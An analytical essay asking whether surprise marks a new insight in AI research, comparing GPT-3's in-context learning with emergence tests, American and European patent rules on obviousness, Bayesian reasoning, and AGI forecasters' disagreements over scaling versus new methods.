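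OpenAI might add that the field had "taught away" from the invention, which in patent law means that prior art discouraged the step. Brown and colleagues quoted critics who thought further expansion was not the path forward. But courts set a fairly high bar for this argument. In *In re Geisler*, an earlier patent had recommended that a protective layer generally be no thinner than about 100 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre), and the court decided this would not have discouraged anyone from trying a thinner one. Kaplan and colleagues' results had given researchers a reason to build larger models.

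GPT-2 could already follow examples a little, so most of GPT-3's in-context learning was a known ability that was unexpectedly strong. A 1991 patent decision on sweeteners is a close parallel, and it involved what Ronald and Sipper call an unsurprising surprise. According to BlueIron, an applicant showed that a mixture of two sweeteners was sweeter than the sum of its parts, but the patent office's board found this insufficient because specialists already expected such mixtures to have this effect.

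Three-digit addition is a better candidate for a difference in kind. Patent applicants may compare an invention with something closer to it than the prior art the examiner cited, as BlueIron's *MPEP § 716.02(e)* illustrates with a chlorinated compound and its near relatives. OpenAI could therefore compare GPT-3 with its own smaller models, and GPT-3 was far better at three-digit addition than any of them. But the next largest model could already solve a few of the problems, so an examiner could call this another difference of degree.

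American courts sometimes link insight to overturning what experts expected. In *Schenck v. Nortron*, the inventor of a wheel-balancing machine had replaced four bolted parts with a single piece. His competitor argued that this change was trivial. But engineers had believed such machines needed something to damp their vibrations, and the one-piece design removed that need. The court upheld the patent, finding an insight "contrary to the understandings and expectations of the art". The surprise counted because it came from the inventor's change.

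### Newly noticed properties of old things

The imaginary application concerned a new model. *Requirements of Rejection Based on Inherency; Burden of Proof* (USPTO, 2024) sets out another American rule, for when someone discovers a new property of something that already exists. In *Atlas Powder v. Ireco*, a 1999 case about explosives, earlier compositions already contained enough air to meet the patent's requirement, although nobody had recognised that this mattered. The court ruled that discovering an unnoticed property of an old composition, or a scientific explanation of how it works, does not make the composition new.

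A court applied the same idea in a 1985 case about titanium alloys. The applicants had claimed a corrosion-resistant alloy with small amounts of nickel and molybdenum. A Russian article had already described an alloy with proportions inside the claimed ranges, but it did not mention corrosion. The court held that the alloy was the same and must therefore have the same properties, whoever discovered them. The rule applies only when the earlier product necessarily has the property, not when it merely might.

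GPT-2 and GPT-3 have different parameters, so this rule would not count against GPT-3. It applies to the skills people found in GPT-3 after its release, because finding them did not make it a new model. Whether it applies to chain-of-thought prompting is less clear, since a new prompt is a way of using a model. An old device defeats a claim to a method only if it would necessarily carry out that method in normal use, and PaLM did not write out intermediate steps when users gave it ordinary prompts.

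The rule would also have prevented Kamerlingh Onnes from patenting mercury, because mercury had always lost its resistance when cooled to just above 4 kelvin. The BCS theory, which later explained superconductivity, would not have made mercury patentable either. Yet the discovery of superconductivity seems a clear case of new insight. Patent law encourages people to make new things and processes, so refusing a patent on an old material does not mean that its newly found properties are uninteresting. Using this rule to argue that GPT-3 contained no new insight would mean assuming that only a new method can be a new insight.

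### The bonus effect in Europe

The European Patent Office (EPO) also treats an unexpected effect as a sign of an inventive step, its term for non-obviousness. The effect does not have to be an improvement, but applicants must describe it precisely, and a phrase like "unexpectedly good" properties is not enough. *Unexpected technical effect; bonus effect*, from the EPO's guidelines for examiners, adds an exception. If a skilled person would have arrived at the invention anyway, for example because there was no real alternative (a "one-way street"), the unexpected effect is merely a bonus and the invention remains obvious. A collection of the EPO's case law, *Secondary indicia in the assessment of inventive step*, cites a decision that applies this exception to a surprising effect that an obvious measure inevitably produces.

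An example in the EPO's *Inventive step* resembles a series of language models. In a known series of compounds, the insecticidal effect grows with the number of carbon atoms. The next compound in the series is obvious, even if it has an unexpected additional effect. In the version of the guidelines on xepc.eu, an unofficial website, the additional effect is that the compound kills some insects but not others. If model size takes the place of carbon atoms, the falling loss corresponds to the growing insecticidal effect and GPT-3's arithmetic to the unexpected selectivity. Under this reading, the arithmetic was a bonus that did not make the larger model any less obvious.

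The comparison only works if making the model larger was the only obvious step. OpenAI skipped a large range of sizes, so GPT-3 does not correspond to the next compound in a series. Researchers in 2020 also had several other ways to improve language models, such as training them to read in both directions or giving them documents to search. Under the EPO's guidelines, there is no one-way street if a skilled person would have to choose from a range of possibilities, and an unexpected effect may then support an inventive step. A lawyer for OpenAI would therefore emphasise the alternatives, although an opponent would cite the scaling laws to argue that a larger model was the obvious choice.

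Another example on xepc.eu concerns a choice that the EPO treats as inventive. The yield of a chemical process rises steadily with temperature between 50 and 130 °C, but someone finds that it is much higher than expected between 63 and 65 °C. Nobody had explored this range before, and the higher yield is an unexpected effect. GPT-3's size was also unexplored, but its loss was close to what the scaling laws predicted, so only its individual skills could count as the unexpected effect.

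The rule affects valuable products. Mondaq's *EPO Technical Board of Appeal relies on bonus effect case law* reports that an appeal board ruled that Amgen's patent on taking the drug apremilast by mouth was obvious, because the effect the company had demonstrated was only a bonus. An American examiner would weigh such an effect together with the other evidence, but in Europe it cannot make an already obvious step inventive.

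### Fixing the observer and the baseline

The table compares how the three sets of rules use surprise. Its last row gives a likely result for GPT-3's in-context learning, which nobody has formally tested under any of them.

| | Emergence test | American patent law | European patent law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Someone who fully knows the design | A person of ordinary skill | A skilled person |
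| Baseline | What follows easily from the design | The closest prior art | The prior art and the choices it left open |
| Required besides surprise | A designed system, two distinct languages and a gap that is hard to close | Evidence of a significant difference, preferably one in kind | A step that was not already obvious |
| GPT-3's in-context learning | Passes, as GPT-2's would | Mostly a difference of degree | A bonus, if enlarging the model was the obvious step |

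Each set of rules specifies an observer and a baseline, so some surprises don't count. Someone who had never read the GPT-2 paper might be astonished by GPT-3, but that would not count under any of these rules. The observer in the emergence test knows the finished system and has trouble explaining it, while the skilled person in patent law knows only the earlier work and has to anticipate the new system. Based on the scaling laws, someone could reasonably have expected GPT-3 to work and still have been unable to explain how it works. For that person, GPT-3 would be emergent under the first test and obvious under patent law.

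Surprise alone is not enough under any of these rules. Ronald and colleagues also require a designed system and a separate language for describing its behaviour, and they discount a surprise that the observer can easily dispel. The EPO requires that the step leading to an unexpected effect was not obvious in itself, and the apremilast patent failed this requirement.

Specifying an observer does not remove disagreement either. Gwern and nostalgebraist were both well informed in May 2020 but had different expectations. A patent examiner would have to decide which of them was closer to the person of ordinary skill. In patent disputes, the parties submit evidence and a tribunal decides. The nearest equivalent for GPT-3 was the NeurIPS awards committee, which did not have to say whose expectations it was using.

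## Can surprise be the criterion for a new insight?

Neither the emergence test nor patent law lets surprise settle a question by itself. A bolder view is that in AI research it can. Applied to GPT-3, the argument has four steps:

1. A new insight changes what informed people expect.
2. Whatever changes what informed people expect surprises them.
3. GPT-3 surprised informed people.
4. So GPT-3 contained a new insight.

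Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The first two together imply that every new insight surprises people, but a surprise could still contain no insight. The conclusion also requires that whatever surprises informed people contains a new insight. Using surprise as a criterion therefore depends on two claims, that every new insight is surprising and that every surprise contains a new insight, and either could be false while the other is true.

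There is a good case that a surprising result gives new insight, even without a new method. Suppose a specialist who knows the published research gives a result a 2 per cent chance, and it then appears. Unless this was bad luck, the specialist was wrong about language models in some way. Correcting that mistake means learning something about them, whether the result came from a new network design or a larger budget. The sudden drop in mercury's resistance is an example of insight that did not require a new method.

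The method criterion also gives odd results. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3's training text was new, but people learned little about intelligence from it. A description of the method may also leave out most of what people want to know. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described AI as "grown more than designed" and said that it was becoming harder to understand exactly how capable it is, according to BusinessToday's *No one is prepared for the consequences*. If he is right, researchers learn a great deal from a finished model that they could not have learned from the method used to train it. When a company keeps its method secret, outsiders cannot apply the method criterion, but they can still compare the model's behaviour with what they expected.

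### Surprises without an insight

The usual objection to using surprise as the criterion is Turing's point that people overlook the consequences of what they know. For example, most people are surprised to hear that in a room of 23 people, the probability that at least two share a birthday is about 51 per cent. The calculation needs only multiplication. The second person has a 364 in 365 chance of avoiding the first person's birthday, the third has a 363 in 365 chance of avoiding both, and so on. After 23 people the product is 0.49. People are surprised because they haven't done the calculation, and the result contains no new idea about probability.

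A defender of the surprise criterion has two replies. The first is that the birthday result does not surprise informed people, because they have done the calculation, whereas nobody could have calculated GPT-3's scores in advance. The second is that every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, yet some proofs contain deep insights. Both replies seem right, so the fact that GPT-3's abilities followed from known ingredients does not show that they contained no insight. But we also cannot tell from the amount of surprise which consequences are insights, since the birthday result astonishes people more than many important theorems do.

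Surprises about something other than AI are a bigger problem. If OpenAI had announced in 2019 that it would spend a hundred times as much on training as anyone thought, informed people would have been surprised and would have expected more from its next model, but they would have learned only about OpenAI's finances, not about intelligence. nostalgebraist had a surprise of this kind. The GPT-3 paper disappointed him, but he later wrote that he was "blindsided" when OpenAI released an interface that let outsiders use the model. He had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice and that OpenAI was only using it to study the model. So GPT-3 surprised him because he had misjudged OpenAI's intentions.

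A result can also surprise people because it is wrong. If the test questions left in GPT-3's training text had produced most of its high scores, readers would have been just as surprised in May 2020, but they would eventually have learned a lesson about how to design tests.

One could restrict the criterion to surprises at true results about how AI systems behave. That would exclude these examples, but someone would have to find out why a result occurred before deciding whether the surprise counts, so the criterion would depend largely on the explanation rather than the surprise.

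### Insights without a surprise

Not every new insight surprises informed people, because they can learn something gradually. Suppose a researcher assigns a 1 per cent probability to the hypothesis that language models will keep improving as they grow. Each experiment has a 70 per cent chance of a favourable result if the hypothesis is true and a 50 per cent chance if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, a favourable result multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 1.4 and an unfavourable one multiplies them by 0.6. If the hypothesis is true, the researcher needs about 110 experiments on average to reach 99 per cent confidence. No single result carries more than about 1.7 bits of surprisal, so the researcher changes their mind without any one result being very surprising.

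New methods can also arrive without surprising anyone. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, which would make a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. They attribute this largely to many small changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Someone who had trusted the trend would not have been surprised in any of those years, even though researchers had to invent the changes. Perhaps none of the changes was fundamental on its own, but together they were a large advance that a test based on surprise would have missed.

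A finding can also be a discovery even if someone foresaw it, as Kamerlingh Onnes did his result of April 1911. The same may be true of in-context learning for some people at OpenAI. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the chief executive of Anthropic, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. Amodei recalled that around the transition from GPT-1 to GPT-2, the model could continue a list of house prices and floor areas it had never seen, in effect fitting a line to the numbers, though not very well. Someone who had watched this would have found GPT-3's use of examples much less strange than an outsider did. However, Amodei was speaking about seven years later, and hindsight may have improved his memory.

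The transformer is the usual example of a new method that caused little surprise at first. A defender of the surprise criterion could date the insight to when people later recognised what transformers could do, but this would give the inventors at Google less credit than the people who scaled up their design.

GPT-3 and emergent misalignment are examples of the opposite error, in which a surprise involves no new method. They count as errors only if an insight has to be a new method, which the two sides dispute. The announcement about spending is a fairer counterexample because it would involve no new method, finding or understanding of AI.

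### Whose surprise counts

GPT-3 surprised some informed people, such as Gwern, but not the fourth NeurIPS reviewer. Amodei told Patel that progress in the three years since they last spoke had gone roughly as he expected.

If a result counts as a new insight whenever it surprises at least one informed person, almost every result will count. If 100 informed people each independently have a 5 per cent chance of having thought a result very unlikely, the chance that it surprises at least one of them is 99.4 per cent. Hardly any result would count if it had to surprise all of them. A majority rule avoids both extremes, but whether a result counts then depends on who is in the group.

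Whether a result counts as surprising also depends on how well informed the people judging it have to be. Inside information, such as the smaller GPT-3 models' scores, removes surprise, so a better-informed group will find fewer insights. A rule that counts only the best-informed people's surprise would leave out most of those who learned something from GPT-3.

### Repair by recorded forecasts

Some of these problems would disappear if a fixed panel wrote down its forecasts in advance. Suppose twenty specialists give probabilities for a list of possible results before each large model appears, and a result counts as a new insight if the average probability they gave it was below 5 per cent. The test would not depend on the specialists' memories of what they expected, and the panel could include both Gwern and nostalgebraist.

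However, even a well-calibrated panel would be surprised regularly. Of 200 results to which it gives a 5 per cent chance, about ten will occur. If surprise were the criterion, the number of supposed insights would therefore grow with the number of questions asked, and an overconfident panel would record even more.

The members would also get used to surprises. After GPT-3, they would give a higher probability to unexpected skills in large models, so a later jump of the same size might not pass the threshold. This is reasonable for a measure of surprise, but it would be strange to say that a discovery contains less insight because researchers have seen several others like it.

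A panel can only forecast outcomes that somebody thinks to ask about. Betley and colleagues avoided this problem by polling experts after finding emergent misalignment but before publishing it. Other laboratories could do the same, but they would have to mix the real outcome with invented ones, because experts asked about one very strange result will suspect that it happened.

This repair gives a much better measurement of surprise and removes hindsight from it. It cannot show whether the surprising result contained an insight.

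### Repair by explanation

Ronald and colleagues were interested in how easily an observer can dispel a surprise. One might say that a surprise marks a new insight only if it persists after an explanation. The birthday result would fail this test, since the surprise largely goes away once one does the calculation. A high score would also fail if it turned out to come from leaked test questions.

A surprise test would also exclude some of the best insights and favour unsolved puzzles, because a good explanation makes a result less surprising. By that test, superconductivity would have stopped being a new insight in 1957, when physicists came to understand it.

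A better test for new insight would be whether explaining the surprising result requires an idea that people didn't already have. nostalgebraist suggested two explanations of GPT-3's arithmetic that would give different results on this test. The model might have learned ordinary arithmetic from the many numbers in its training text. Or it might have a general ability to work out unfamiliar formal systems from examples, which could include an invented arithmetic where the plus sign has another meaning. He thought the second possibility would be "wild", because it would amount to a kind of general intelligence that does not depend on language.

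He also pointed out that OpenAI's test was a poor way to tell the two apart, since its prompts contained 50 correct sums. A model that already knew arithmetic should not need so many, because a few examples rule out almost all the alternatives. A test with an invented arithmetic would have been more informative.

Under this version, GPT-3's score would be less of an insight if ordinary arithmetic explained it, however surprised people had been. But applying this version requires already being able to recognise a new idea, which is what the criterion was meant to help us do.

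### Repair by change of theory

Following Paul Horwich's account of surprise, one could count only surprises that force people to give up a theory. This test fits the mercury experiments well, because only the sudden jump contradicted Kamerlingh Onnes's model. It also excludes the announcement about spending, at least if only theories of intelligence count.

The surprise criterion is harder to apply to GPT-3, because researchers in 2020 did not share a theory. Gwern gave up his belief that the scaling curves were about to bend, but Amodei had not held that belief. He told Patel that he had written a document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and that he had seen very little since that conflicted with it. So GPT-3 went against one informed person's theory and supported another's. A historian who wanted a single answer would have to decide which theory the field held, and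 it may not have held one.

Many people's expectations were also too vague for any result to contradict. Someone who believed only that language models have limits could have accepted GPT-3's scores without changing their mind. If surprise is the criterion, the people with the most precise theories find the most insights, because their theories are the easiest to contradict.

Of the first three repairs, this one probably comes closest to what people mean by a new insight into how something works. But its success does not depend on surprise. The researcher with 110 experiments also changed theory without ever being very surprised. The change of theory is what matters, and surprise is one way people discover that they need to make it.

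### Repair by treating surprise as evidence

One can also give up the idea of a criterion and treat surprise as a clue. How good a clue it is depends on how often it accompanies new insights and how often it occurs without them. The following figures are invented, and "new insight" here means a new method, because that is the easiest kind to check. Suppose 20 per cent of notable results rest on a new method. Surprise follows 70 per cent of those results and 40 per cent of the others. (Notable results surprise people often, which is partly why they are notable.) Out of 1,000 notable results, this gives:

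| | Surprising | Not surprising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| No new method | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

Of the 460 surprising results, 140 rest on a new method, so the probability that a surprising result rests on one is 140/460, or 0.30. For an unsurprising result, it is 60/540, or 0.11. Learning that a result surprised people therefore raises the probability of a new method from 0.20 to 0.30, which is useful but still leaves a new method unlikely.

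Using surprise as the criterion would misclassify 380 of the 1,000 results, of which 320 are surprises without a new method and 60 are new methods without a surprise. Always answering that there was no new method would misclassify only 200. With these figures, surprise is evidence of a new method because it makes one more likely, but using it as the criterion produces more errors than ignoring it.

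The answer depends on how many times more often surprise follows a new method than another notable result. Nobody has measured these rates, but if they are 70 and 40 per cent, the ratio is 1.75. A surprising result multiplies the odds of a new method by this ratio. Those odds start at 1 to 4, so the ratio must be above 4 before a surprising result is more likely than not to rest on a new method. Rates of 70 and 17 per cent would meet that condition.

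Asking more people helps if their reactions are independent. If three independent observers are all surprised, and the rates above apply to each, the likelihood ratio is 1.75³, or about 5.4, and the probability of a new method rises to 0.57. But researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so ten surprised researchers may provide little more evidence than one.

If a company has published its recipe, surprise doesn't help us judge whether the method was new, because we can read what the company did. Surprise is useful when the recipe is secret, as with Claude Mythos Preview, but it is only weak evidence of a new method. It should be better evidence of a new finding, because people are rarely very surprised by something they already knew.

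### What follows for prosaic AGI

Christiano called AGI prosaic if people could build it without finding fundamentally new ideas about intelligence or running into unknown unknowns. How likely that is depends a good deal on what counts as new.

If surprise is the criterion for a new insight, scaling alone can end the current paradigm. A company could train a larger model with the same method, and if the model astonished informed people, it would contain a new insight. The claim that present methods will be enough would then require that nothing very surprising happens before AGI. Suppose reaching AGI takes ten more generations of models, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of astonishing informed people. The chance that none of them does is only 11 per cent, even if the method never changes.

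The final step raises a further problem because, as Christiano noted, the absence of new ideas in a finished AGI would itself be surprising. If someone gave prosaic AGI a probability of 10 per cent, its arrival would carry 3.3 bits of surprisal for them. By the surprise criterion, it might then contain a new insight and so not be prosaic. For anyone who considers prosaic AGI unlikely enough, the criterion rules it out by definition, whatever engineers build. The criterion therefore cannot help settle whether prosaic AGI is possible.

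If only new methods count as new insights, the claim about present methods can be true even though systems behave in ways nobody foresaw. GPT-3 would be an early example, and a future AGI might be a much more dramatic one. The claim can then be tested, but people who rely on it may feel safer than they should. Christiano's case for starting alignment research at once assumed that existing proposals depended only weakly on the details people would learn by building the system, such as the network's design or training tricks. Emergent misalignment came from a standard method, but it was more than a detail of that kind because it changed what researchers knew about how training can make a model hostile. AGI that used only known methods could still produce discoveries like this, and some might come too late.

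One reply is to judge Christiano's two conditions separately instead of combining them into a single verdict about insight. We would ask whether the builders needed a fundamentally new idea, and then whether any unknown unknown turned up, meaning something nobody had thought to ask about. GPT-3 needed no fundamentally new idea, and it arguably turned up no unknown unknown either, because OpenAI had trained it to answer an open question. The olympiad gold medals involved new training methods but no unknown unknown. Emergent misalignment was an unknown unknown that appeared without new training methods.

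I find no reason in Christiano's essay to merge the two conditions, and separating them removes much of the confusion. It also shows that the surprise criterion is a poor version of his second condition, because a result can be very improbable without being something nobody had thought of. But judgement is still needed. AGI must meet both conditions to be prosaic, so, taken literally, a single trivial unknown unknown would disqualify a system. A sensible reading would count only unknown unknowns that change the alignment problem, and researchers could disagree about which ones do.

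### Who says that new insights are needed

Most recent statements about whether AGI needs a breakthrough use a version of the method criterion, but they differ widely on what counts as a new method. Gary Marcus (2025), a professor emeritus at New York University and well-known critic of the field, described the scaling hypothesis as the idea that AGI would come "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (the chips used for training). He has long argued that this was unlikely to work. By his definition, any change beyond more data and chips shows that scaling was not enough.

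Amodei counted much more as scaling. He told Patel that ideas of the form "we need a new method to do something" do not matter very much, and that his document had listed about seven things that do. These are the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, two items related to numerical stability, and a training goal that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or winning rewards in reinforcement learning. So when AI companies added a large phase of reinforcement learning to pretraining, Amodei saw it as more scaling, though Marcus could reasonably see it as something else.

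Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting is whether larger versions of existing designs will be enough or AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. They write that people who think scaling is enough also expect "incremental architectural improvements along the way", while many on the other side expect only targeted innovations. It isn't obvious how an incremental improvement differs from a targeted innovation, yet the two groups' estimated dates are far apart. The first group expects AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s, and the part of the second group closest to the first expects it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s.

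Genewein and colleagues try to distinguish "evolution" of the current paradigm from a "paradigm shift". They report a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. The missing parts include much longer memory and the ability to keep learning after training. They call these evolutions because a very large community already works on them. A paradigm shift would be something like a completely new architecture or training procedure, which they say is by nature hard to predict.

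This makes the definition of a method depend partly on expectations. If nobody had been working on continual learning, a sudden solution might have looked like a paradigm shift, though the technique would be the same. But Genewein and colleagues do not treat surprise as sufficient. They list unexpected new capabilities among the uncertainties of scaling, so a larger model that surprised everyone would still belong to the scaling path.

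Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he would bet there is another new architecture to find, as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, the older recurrent networks. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes this and takes it as an admission that he was right. But Altman predicted only that a better architecture exists, which one can believe without believing that AGI needs it. Marcus has a stronger point when he contrasts the remark with Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, to know how to build AGI.

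Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was clearer in November 2025. The Decoder (2025) reports that he called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and thought the field needed fundamental research again, because models should learn more efficiently, as people do. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. His standard requires both a method nobody has yet and an ability that models lack. By that standard, scaling could produce many more surprises without supplying what is missing. TechRadar's *AGI is a pipe dream until we solve one big problem* (2025) reported a similar view among researchers at that year's NeurIPS conference, who thought AGI would require an overhaul of how people build and train AI.

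A few people use understanding as the criterion instead. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) argues that a lack of theory, not data, limits progress towards AGI. It describes opponents who might admit that AGI needs a few new ideas, for example about planning or causal reasoning, but who consider these unimportant compared with scaling laws. If understanding is the criterion, a new architecture or a shocking test score would not be enough, because the field would still lack an explanation of what general intelligence is.

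Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, comes closest to using surprise as the criterion. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he compared a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the shock of December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in a well-known American school competition and former contestants felt that everything was about to change. A mathematician at Anthropic said they had found the proof with help from the company's Claude model, and mathematicians were still checking it. Wang thinks the remaining gaps are specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, and he does not conclude that AI needs new insights. For him, a shock shows how far AI has come, and it can occur even if no further ideas are needed.

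Which discoveries count as landmarks can change a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* replies to people who think AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. It lists the main discoveries behind today's chatbots, including the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and written-out reasoning in 2024. All of these are methods or ways of using models, and the list doesn't include GPT-3 or in-context learning.

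The post then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for *a* years has a probability of *a* / (*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25 per cent, and the median wait is nine years. If GPT-3's findings were as important as the transformer, the last such advance was in 2020, so the median wait falls to six years, with a 25 per cent chance of an advance within two. The rule is very crude, but the example shows that people who disagree about what counts as an insight may disagree about dates for that reason alone.

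### Moving the goalposts

A critic could say that neither criterion forces anyone to admit a mistake. Under the method criterion, one side can call a technique a refinement while the other calls it the breakthrough that the sceptics had predicted. Under the surprise criterion, one side can claim that a new model surprised them and the other that it did not, and usually nobody can check.

The charge is fair against people who change their definitions after seeing the result, but less fair against someone who fixed them beforehand. Amodei says he wrote his list in 2017, and reinforcement learning fits it without stretching. One can still object that the list allows too much. Amodei could answer by naming something that would count against it, such as a system that reached AGI mainly because engineers had hand-coded rules of reasoning into it.

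Marcus has the opposite problem, because he defines scaling so narrowly that nobody at the frontier seems to be testing it any more. The current recipe, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, already includes tools, inference-time reasoning, several stages of fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on artificial tasks. If AGI came from such a system, Marcus could say he was right about scaling, but that would tell us little about whether the companies were on the right path.

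Sarma and colleagues suggest that the dispute over scaling could be settled by testing models that cost $10 billion or more to train. The tests would cover problems unlike those in the training data, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. If the models still fail despite the additional computation, the case for new approaches becomes stronger. This is a reasonable test of what such models can do, but a success would leave the question of new insights open unless people also knew how the company had trained the model. If the company had used an unpublished technique, the model might have succeeded because of the additional computation or because of the technique.

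People could avoid much of this by writing two predictions. One would be about method, for example that the first AGI will use only network designs and training procedures that researchers had published by the end of 2026. The other would list the abilities and failures that the forecaster expects, with probabilities. The record could then show that someone was right about the method and badly wrong about the behaviour. Checking the prediction about method would still require the builders to disclose what they did, and the companies most likely to build AGI now publish much less about their methods than OpenAI did about GPT-3 in 2020.
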